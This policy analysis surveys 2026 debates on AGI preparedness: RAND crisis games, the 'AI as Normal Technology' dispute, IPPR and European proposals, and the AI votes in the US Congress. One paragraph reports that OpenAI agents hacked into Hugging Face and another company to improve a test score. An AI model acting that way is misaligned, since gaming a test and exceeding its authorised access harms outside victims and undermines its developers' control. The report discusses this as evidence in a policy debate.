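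### What RAND's crisis games reveal

RAND has tested how people might respond to such crises in hundreds of "Day After" games, so called because players face a plausible crisis that advanced AI has already caused. In the Cyber Surprise sessions, for example, players acted as the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in an emergency. Two reports, each covering 26 games, combine results from different scenarios.

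| | Loss of control | Economic and social disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 2025 to February 2026 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Games | 26 | 26 |
| Scenarios | Remote Control; Cyber Surprise; Business and Civil Society; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; European Energy | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |

The Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both sets, so adding them to get 52 games may count some twice. The other four scenarios in the loss-of-control set presumably ran at least once each, so the sets can share at most 22 games, and the true total is between 30 and 52. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, some of which may also be in the loss-of-control set.

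The economic games typically lasted two hours and had ten to 16 players, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. The players came from America, Europe and Asia. Some had worked in government, some led businesses or civil-society groups, and others studied AI policy or worked at think tanks. RAND staff took notes on a standard template, used an internal AI tool to combine the findings, and then checked the results.

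In nearly all of these games, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also warned that if companies replaced employees with AI, the government would collect less income tax just as more people needed its help. Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could increase unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing economic ground.

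RAND recommends that policymakers:

- monitor the labour market in real time, and authorise emergency spending in advance so that it starts when job losses pass a set level;
- evaluate frontier AI independently of the companies;
- write plans for dealing with dominant AI companies, from sharing information to emergency intervention;
- try out shorter working weeks, universal basic income, national service and more paid care work before a crisis;
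- coordinate taxes and trade measures with other countries, so that companies cannot escape them by moving.

Players in the security games kept asking for better information and for plans written before the crisis. In Cyber Surprise, a game RAND ran six times in 2025, players did not know how capable the Chinese system was, or even how far comparable American models had progressed. They wanted clear instructions for protecting infrastructure, managing the economic damage and working with allies.

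A separate scenario, "Robot Insurgency", produced similar requests. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists as priorities rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

RAND also ran seven games, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, in which China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety before escalating to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. State and local officials might face such attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends naming in advance who would lead the response and setting up joint procedures with allies for deciding who was behind an attack.

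Games are good at exposing gaps like this. If former officials can't work out who has the authority to act, or what they would need to know, a real government may have the same problem. Rich Girven, who works on the games at RAND, says they add "structured feedback" to a field that is still largely speculative.

The exercises can't show how likely any of these crises is, because RAND's staff choose the crisis. LING MAO closes American access to Chinese networks because RAND's staff wrote it that way, and a player who then worries about losing access is reacting to the script. Repeated warnings about unemployment are weak evidence about future unemployment when the scenarios are about economic disruption. Players also know that nobody will die if they escalate, and two hours is too short for much of the bargaining that a real crisis would involve.

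RAND's "Two Moonshots" game, in which American and Chinese developers compete to reach AGI, produced one finding relevant to Rideout. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* reports that players who took a first-mover advantage more seriously were more willing to consider measures that would speed up American AI but might make a crisis less stable. This fits Frelinger and Mueller's concern about winner-takes-all thinking. But players who already favoured a tough line on China may also have been more inclined to believe in the advantage, so the finding does not prove that the belief made players more willing to consider such measures. RAND could test this by giving similar groups of players different intelligence reports about how long an AGI lead would last.

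### Preparation outside government

Private companies would have to do much of the work that players asked for. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do under existing law. They expect governments to be too slow to manage the risks alone.

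Their first concern is safety inside the companies that build and use AI. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI for high-risk work could set up separate risk teams, give staff a formal way to raise concerns with senior managers, and write safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Smaller companies could start by putting a named executive in charge, listing their uses of AI and sorting them by risk, and making sure people can override consequential decisions.

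Large customers, investors and insurers could also reward safer developers, for example by including safety standards in contracts. Employers, unions, charities and community groups could prepare for job losses by retraining workers and moving them to other jobs. They could also give people reliable information about AI. This would help in a crisis like the one in Societal Warfare, where the foreign campaign succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies.

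Companies could start on most of this without waiting for legislation, which is an advantage if AGI is close. The smaller precautions would be useful even if AGI were decades away, since a hospital that can work without its software is safer during an ordinary outage. Commercial pressure is less likely to restrain a frontier developer, because customers may prefer the most capable model to the safest one, and insurers could not realistically cover the losses from a war between the United States and China.

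## Policies that do not assume superintelligence is near

Some researchers think that planning around superintelligence leads governments to the wrong policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet. They think AI could be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, but they expect the change to take decades. Other critics care less about the pace and want governments to deal with the companies that control AI now and to decide what the technology is for.

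### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages that people tend to group together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new working practices, laws and habits. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the other stages.

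Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had replaced their steam engines with electric motors but gained little until they rearranged their factories around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late for an early warning. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require them to be. Learning from experience is also slow when errors can cause serious harm. AlphaZero,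 a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

Even in office work, many people can adopt AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan (2026) applied the argument to software in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers. Writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, installing and maintaining it. If AI made coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a project would still take 70% of the time it takes now, so output would rise by about 43%. Even if coding were instant, output would rise by only 50%.

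That limit holds only while people have to do the other two-thirds. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly once it exists. The electricity precedent is weakest for research inside AI companies. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but an AI that automates AI research would improve its owner's product, and the owner would not have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it.

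### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they would focus on limiting what AI systems have the power to do. Organisations can give a system access only to the data and tools it needs, monitor and audit it, and build in cut-offs that stop it when something goes wrong.

They think the model is the wrong place to stop most misuse, because a request rarely shows how the output will be used. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect the recipient in either case. In biology, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen orders whether or not the customer used AI.

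"AI as Normal Technology" proposes policies for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when harm comes. According to the paper, three of its four groups of measures are useful however AI develops. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill through research on risks, disclosure by developers and technical expertise in government. The third includes early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

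The fourth group includes openly released models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies would make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing the policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The opposite approach is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce it, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A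 single leak of a restricted model could defeat the policy, and defenders who had relied on the restriction would have little other protection. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access that serious safety research needs. Those companies would also gain power over everyone who used their models, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people exploiting AI than about AI escaping control.

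The concern about concentrated power is a good argument against licensing a handful of developers. It applies less directly to Plan A, which would let dozens of companies catch up, or to MIRI's treaty, which would stop all developers. But those plans would give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power, which Narayanan and Kapoor would be unlikely to find reassuring.

### The argument over emergency measures

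In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers are different. Models acquire abilities that their developers did not foresee, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary limits on what companies may release.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it:

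- restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm;
- burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse;
- bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They accept that such measures can still be justified, but would demand stronger reasons for them. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. The government eventually backed down, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

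They also argue that nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI, because a bomb needs enriched uranium and AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. This seems wrong for training the most capable models, which takes thousands of chips that very few companies can make. Their argument is stronger for abilities that already exist. They estimate that openly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so keeping a dangerous model private delays the spread of its abilities by only that long.

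The same few months are a problem for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers do not have to go through the slow process of organisational change. Hospitals, schools and small councils do, so if the pair's theory of diffusion is right, they will be slow to adopt new defences and attackers will reach them first. A six-month restriction could double the time a hospital has to prepare, even though it is short compared with decades of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, accepting that limiting access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders a head start.

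Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in hospitals, schools, power grids and small businesses, and to extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. They also propose tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts try to get around the safeguards against biological attacks. Governments have done little of this so far. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the number of agencies and legislators who must cooperate, and note that restricting AI companies can take a single presidential order. That explains the neglect well, but it also means their preferred policy depends on the American government becoming much better at ordinary administration.

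### What they and the *AI 2027* authors agree on

In July 2025, participants at a workshop looked for strong disagreements between the two camps about the near future, but found none. The workshop led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with three of the *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. The table lists the main points on which the two camps agreed and disagreed.

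| Subject | Both sides | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | A normal technology that spreads gradually | Building strong AGI requires slow learning in the real world | Automated research will bring it quickly |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | People will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years | Some benchmarks show how close automated research is |
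| Alignment | Unsolved, and never safe as the only defence | Other controls can manage much of the risk | Other controls will fail against superhuman AI |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Outside bottlenecks will prevent superintelligence | It may cause an intelligence explosion |

They also agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test the developers' models, and that the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. In their view, governments should hire people who understand AI, and current AI systems should not run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on their own.

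In 2025 everyone agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". That agreement has not lasted. A year later the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the statement that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The statement contains no equivalent test for the *AI 2027* view. According to the statement, work was still under way on measures that would show in advance which future was coming.

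### How the argument has held up in 2026

AI has improved very quickly at things that are easy to check. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* contrasts the 722 manuscripts in which OpenAI claims to have settled 377 open mathematical questions with the chatbot at the columnist's bank, which still cannot sort out a funds transfer. The columnist thinks mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly. But AI developers are trying to speed up adoption themselves. Anthropic, for example, has launched a joint venture, Ode, to place its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry.

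The American economy shows little sign of upheaval. When Thompson wrote in May, growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Narayanan says in a note about a chart Anthropic published in September that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off.

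His research group has found one likely reason. According to the keynote, the accuracy of leading models rose steeply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% on a test might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, which is useful, or it might fail any given task 30% of the time. In the second case, its chance of getting a daily job right ten days in a row is about 3%. The benchmarks his group examined do not distinguish between these two cases.

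All this fits the normal-technology view, but most of it also fits the *AI 2027* view, because both sides expected gradual diffusion until strong AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against reading too much into such events. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that readers disappointed by GPT-5 had accepted their thesis, which never depended on models being weak. Ordinary growth figures are similarly poor evidence about what would happen if companies automated AI research.

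Narayanan argued in his note that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress, because everyone using similar models may end up with similar ideas. But METR guessed that AI was the main reason progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so automation apparently has done so at one company. A doubling is still far from an intelligence explosion, though, and METR measured it with the sort of benchmarks that Narayanan thinks people over-interpret.

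The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and another company in July are harder to reconcile with the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor had imagined a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and resorts to theft. They expected its owners to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. OpenAI's agents similarly resorted to hacking to improve a test score, and OpenAI did halt some work and tighten its controls. But the harm happened during testing, before any customer had adopted the agents, so slow adoption did not protect the victims. Better security at the two companies would have helped, which supports the case for resilience. But the incident also undermines the assumption that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development.

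Narayanan's position has moved a little closer to regulating development. In the keynote he said that self-improving AI deserved to be taken seriously, though he was not very worried about it. He argued that AI is much better at work a computer can check than at creative work, and that a new medicine would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. In the later note he adds that the people who handle work too vague to specify as a task are both a bottleneck and a safeguard. AI that improved itself without them would remove the safeguard, and he considers that process a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

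ControlAI's British bill already has roughly that aim, but it adds prison sentences. Narayanan's version would have the same weakness if human oversight became a formality. He and Kapoor warned in 2025 that people who must review every decision tend to start approving decisions without scrutiny.

### Who controls AI now

Some critics think the argument about superintelligence gives AI companies too much influence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, criticises reporters for treating people who build AI as the natural authorities on its dangers. The linguist Emily Bender makes the same criticism, and says journalists ignore critics or label them sceptics. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) say some writers treat AGI like an alchemical substance that will dissolve flawed human institutions. These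 criticisms are a reason to hear from people who study labour, competition and public services as well, though they don't show that the warnings are false.

If AI is a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor would worry most about inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press. Their case against restricting development does not apply to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs, as the legal review site Jotwell points out.

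The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, has a detailed programme for some of these problems. In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) accept that AI will be "utterly transformative", do not expect the change to be slow, and want governments to step up work on safety. They criticise European governments for judging their AI policies by investment and the growth of the AI industry, and for giving much less thought to how the public will benefit.

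On corporate power, Powell and Jung start with existing laws. NVIDIA has about 80% of the market for AI chips, and three companies dominate cloud computing. British and EU authorities can already impose rules of conduct on dominant technology firms. They could, for example, make Google negotiate fairly with news publishers and credit a range of sources in its AI answers. Powell and Jung want the authorities to have more staff and to act together, since a company might threaten to leave one country but could hardly abandon all of Europe. They also want public money to support open-source and smaller, specialised models. The obstacle is a lack of political will. The British government has told its competition authority to favour investment, and the authority's new chair is a former Amazon executive.

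They object that many countries give tax breaks for software, which encourage firms to replace employees. They would instead reward firms for making workers more productive, and in the longer run tax income from capital more heavily. Employees would have a say in how their employers use AI, and governments would retrain people for jobs in care and mental health. The tax incentives for productivity would be difficult to administer, because software that lets one accountant do the work of two raises productivity but may also lead the firm to dismiss the second accountant.

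To give the technology a public purpose, Powell and Jung would have governments:

- place AI engineers in schools, hospitals and local councils, where staff can tell them which problems are worth solving;
- pay suppliers for results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of buying software licences;
- require a rising share of data centres to shift their electricity use away from peak hours;
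- require independent audits of high-risk AI products, which would also create business for European auditors;
- buy stakes in AI companies through public funds, and use the returns to pay dividends or help workers who lose their jobs.

They justify the first two with an earlier IPPR finding that 85% of AI applications aim to improve business processes in general and only 15% aim to solve a specific problem in a particular sector. In health, AI firms concentrate on clinical uses such as diagnosis and treatment but neglect prevention.

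The public funds would work only if they held shares in the companies that profit most from AI. Powell and Jung see equity as insurance, because nobody knows whether AI developers or the businesses that use AI will make the largest profits. A British fund that invested mainly in British start-ups would provide little insurance if most of the profits went to a few American developers. A fund that bought shares in those developers would protect the public better, but it would also give the government a financial reason to be lenient with companies it is supposed to restrain.

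## Europe's choices without a leading AI company

Most plans for short timelines depend on the American and Chinese governments, because nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. European governments would have to accept the AI that others build and the pace they set. Even under a US–China deal such as Plan A, European governments would mostly be joining an arrangement they had not made.

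Europe's access to the best models is already uncertain. The United States restricted foreign access to its most advanced models in June 2026, and in October China proposed export controls on model weights, according to TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned that relying on foreign AI would leave European progress "at the mercy of others". She also fears what the models can do, and in September she asked for self-improving AI to slow down and promised to invite the leading companies to discuss it, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Europe therefore wants the companies both to be more cautious and to keep selling it their best products, which weakens its bargaining position with them.

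### The proposed AGI Preparedness Report

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) ask European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report". They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The eleven researchers come from RAND, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and several universities and institutes, including Oxford, Cambridge and MIT. They published the paper in December 2025 and reposted it in May 2026 without updating the research, which stops in November 2025.

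They find Europe unprepared in three ways. First, its governments know too little about frontier AI. The EU's AI Office covers 27 countries and has stronger legal powers than Britain's AI Security Institute, but it started with €46 million, less than half the institute's initial budget. The office's pay scales and hiring rules make it hard to recruit technical experts quickly, and it has no mandate for defence or national security. Germany has no comparable institute.

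Second, Europe is behind in almost everything needed to build AI. European models trail the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. The EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 75% for the United States, though these estimates come from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. In 2023, European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry.

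A one-year delay grows if the leaders automate their research. If they start to progress twice as fast while European companies keep to the old pace, a 12-month gap becomes a 24-month gap after one year. European companies could avoid this by using the leaders' AI for their own research, but only if the leaders let them.

Third, EU policy is too small and too scattered. When Negele and colleagues wrote, the Commission planned five large public-private computing centres, called "gigafactories", with about 500,000 advanced chips in total. OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. The EU also needs unanimity for decisions on tax and much of its foreign policy, so one government can delay the others, as Hungary did when it vetoed €18 billion in aid for Ukraine.

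The AGI Preparedness Report would answer three questions:

- How can Europe benefit economically from AGI while remaining sovereign? This includes deciding which systems Europe must control itself, and whether it should build frontier models at all.
- How can its institutions and societies prepare for rapid change, including job losses, new kinds of attack and a shrinking income from taxes on labour?
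- How can it strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity? Here the options range from backing an American lead to supporting a global pause.

Negele and colleagues want a report before any far-reaching measures because mistakes would be expensive and Europe may get only a few attempts. Hundreds of billions of euros for data centres could be wasted if the technology changed direction. AGI would also affect so many policy areas that separate ministries might work against each other, and technical details can change which policy makes sense.

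Their model is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. It is an awkward precedent because, a year after its publication, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. Negele and colleagues respond that Draghi still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. That defence is fair for a report on slow economic decline, but less reassuring if AGI is close.

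The risk of an expensive mistake is a good reason to be cautious about building data centres, but a weak reason not to hire AI experts. A government that recruited fifty of them would lose little if AGI turned out to be distant, and it would still need people to report on AI.

### Build, defend and lead

CFG did not wait for the Commission. In a later publication, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, it proposes twenty measures of its own and tests them against five possible futures:

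- **Plateau:** progress slows, and freely available models spread.
- **Big AI:** a few companies dominate.
- **Arms Race:** the United States and China compete for strategic advantage.
- **Diplomacy:** an accident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to cooperate.
- **Takeoff:** AI automates its own development.

These came out of an earlier exercise. The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that might shape AI's future and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. Staff discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. One rule alone removed 128 combinations by excluding an escalating US–China race without automated AI research. That rule seems too strict, since governments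 might start racing because they expect automation soon.

To choose policies, seven staff members scored more than forty candidates for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each scenario. They kept twenty that did well across the scenarios and sorted them under three headings:

- **Build** covers Europe's economic capacity. Besides the urgent measures below, it includes fast-moving research agencies, common rules that let companies operate across the EU, and tax systems that can survive a fall in wages.
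- **Defend** is about attacks and foreign pressure. CFG wants secure data centres for military and intelligence work, fewer dependencies in energy and raw materials, and better protection against AI-generated disinformation.
- **Lead** is about international influence. It includes a jointly run research institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and partnerships with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan.

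CFG rates six of the twenty as very urgent.

| Measure | Heading | Political feasibility | Difficulty | Matters most in | Matters least in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unify EU capital markets | Build | Low | High | Big AI, Arms Race | Plateau |
| Hire AI experts at close to industry pay | Build | Medium | High | Takeoff, Arms Race | Plateau |
| Create zones with fast permits for data centres | Build | Medium | Moderate | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
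| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattacks | Defend | High | Moderate | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |
| Research ways to make models, especially open ones, harder to misuse | Defend | Medium | High | Plateau | Big AI |
| Fund basic research on AI safety | Lead | High | Low | Arms Race, Takeoff | Plateau |

Five of the six items on the list matter least if AI progress slows, so the list is for people who take fast progress seriously. CFG argues that they would still be worth having if progress plateaued. For example, better cyber defence would stop ordinary criminals, and expert officials would buy better software.

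CFG looks for measures that help in every scenario, so it passes over those that are vital in only one. An emergency plan for a sudden takeoff might do nothing in the other four scenarios and still be the most important measure a government could prepare. CFG acknowledges that its list may omit measures that suit particular scenarios, and that its scoring ignores how the measures affect each other. Yet it warns governments not to pick and choose among the measures because they depend on each other.

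The ranking is not very firm either. CFG's individual scorecards match the table above, but its conclusion replaces two of the six very urgent measures, hiring experts and making models harder to misuse, with simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over semiconductors.

Unified capital markets look like the wrong priority on a two-year timeline. They require governments to reconcile 27 sets of rules on insolvency and financial supervision, and new investment would then take more years to produce an AI company. Cyber defence and safety research could start within existing agencies and budgets.

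### The single market

The EU has about 440 million consumers and roughly 17% of the world economy. It could make access to that market depend on promises from AI companies, such as a guaranteed supply of their best models. It also influences companies without negotiating with them, because following European rules everywhere is often cheaper than maintaining a separate product for Europe. Most leading AI companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents.

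This influence depends on companies wanting to sell to Europeans more than their home governments want to stop them. The Biden administration put limits on chip exports to 18 EU countries, most of them American allies, under a rule that Washington later revoked. If officials come to see frontier models as strategic weapons, European customers' money will matter less. A company could also sell its best model at home and offer Europe a weaker one.

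### ASML

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked their export to China. In principle, the EU could use the same power against the United States by delaying machines for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC or refusing to service the ones it already has. Negele and colleagues describe this as an extreme scenario and do not recommend it.

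Europe would find it hard to carry out a threat to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. ASML depends on American technology, including lasers from its own Cymer division, so the US government can restrict the company too. Europe also relies on the United States for military protection, cloud computing and energy. Withholding new machines would not stop chips already running in data centres, and refusing to service existing machines would reduce the supply of chips that Europe needs. Stricter controls on China could provoke economic retaliation and speed up Chinese efforts to build rival machines.

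CFG proposes making the threat more believable by dividing it into smaller steps. The EU could first restrict access to joint research, then the licensing of patents, then maintenance and software updates. Governments would decide by qualified majority, so that a rival could not block action by pressuring one country. A common fund would compensate companies for lost sales.

This conflicts with another of CFG's ideas, that Europe could check compliance with a US–China agreement because it stands outside their rivalry. China is unlikely to regard Europe as neutral while the Dutch government enforces American policy on chipmaking machines. Europe may have to choose between using ASML as leverage and being a trusted inspector.

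### The AI Act

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address large-scale dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

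The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. Employees and contractors can also report violations through an anonymous inbox, described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

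These powers are stronger than any the American government has over the same companies through its voluntary testing scheme. They let European officials require information that the companies would otherwise share only voluntarily. It is less certain whether officials can make full use of these powers. A new panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, but the Commission still has to compete with the companies for staff.

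The bigger limit is that the Commission's strongest sanction works by removing a model from the European market. A developer that used its newest model only to automate its own research in California would have no European sales of that model to lose. A fine might still deter the developer because it would have other products to protect, but the Commission could not stop the research by recalling a model that had never been sold. Recalling a model that was on sale would also deprive European hospitals and businesses of a tool that their foreign competitors kept.

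### Whether there is time for a report

Negele and colleagues expect the objection that a report is slow and bureaucratic, and want it finished within six months. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, has shown that this is possible. He was appointed on 3 June 2026 and delivered a plan on 30 November. The plan was due in March 2027, but he brought it forward because AI was advancing so fast, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026).

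Snabe's plan is narrower than an AGI Preparedness Report. It focuses on using AI in sectors such as health, transport and defence, and on the models, chips and computing power this requires. The recommendations are preliminary and do not bind the Commission, which will review progress in March. One target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030. If the world's computing power for AI tripled by then, Europe's would have to grow about ninefold.

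If the median wait for transformative AI is two years and the yearly chance is constant, there is about a 16% chance that it arrives during the six months it takes to write the report. A law that takes three more years has about a 70% chance of coming too late, compared with 65% if legislators start at once. Waiting for the report therefore adds little to the risk that a law comes too late, but it matters more for quick measures. If a hiring campaign takes six months, waiting for the report first raises the chance of being too late from 16% to 29%. Governments with short timelines should start hiring before the report is finished.

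CFG cites a Dutch study of AI and public values as a warning against taking too long over a report. The Dutch government's scientific council spent three and a half years on the study. By CFG's account, the 500-page result came out three weeks before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models.

Negele and colleagues argue that preparing for fast progress remains useful if progress turns out to be slow, whereas preparing for slow progress would leave Europe exposed if it turns out to be fast. But they have no separate plan for a two-year timeline. They leave some questions for the report to answer, including what Europe should do if AGI arrives very quickly.

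They also ask when the EU should switch to faster decision-making, and suggest that one possible trigger could be AI's ability to work on its own on month-long tasks. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the best models would complete about half of such tasks by around July 2027, though they would not do so reliably until later. Still, if von der Leyen commissioned the report in January, its authors might present their proposed trigger at about the time AI reached it.

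## The dispute over US federal law

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which used the Associated Press's race calls. The new Congress sits from 3 January 2027 until January 2029, and forecasters with the shortest timelines expect companies to automate AI research in that period. Members already have draft bills on measures ranging from incident reports to a ban on superintelligence. But President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI and can veto any bill they pass.

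### The votes a law needs

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026), and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Those majorities let them decide which bills come to a vote. But a minority of senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called a filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 votes. Democrats therefore need the votes of at least four Republican senators, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) notes.

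If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with two-thirds majorities in both houses, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat votes to override, 11 of the 44 Republican senators and up to 31 of about 175 House Republicans would have to join them.

AI measures can win large majorities in the Senate. In July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 9 November 2026 it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Neither vote shows that 11 Republican senators would defy the president over AI safety, because the first left the rules to the states and the second was mostly about energy.

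Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. If he blocks every serious AI bill, the next opportunity to pass one comes when a new president takes office in January 2029. Assuming transformative AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, the chance that it arrives before then is about 51% if the median wait is two years, 21% if it is six years and 6% if it is 24 years.

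### What the law requires today

At the federal level, companies mostly regulate themselves. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

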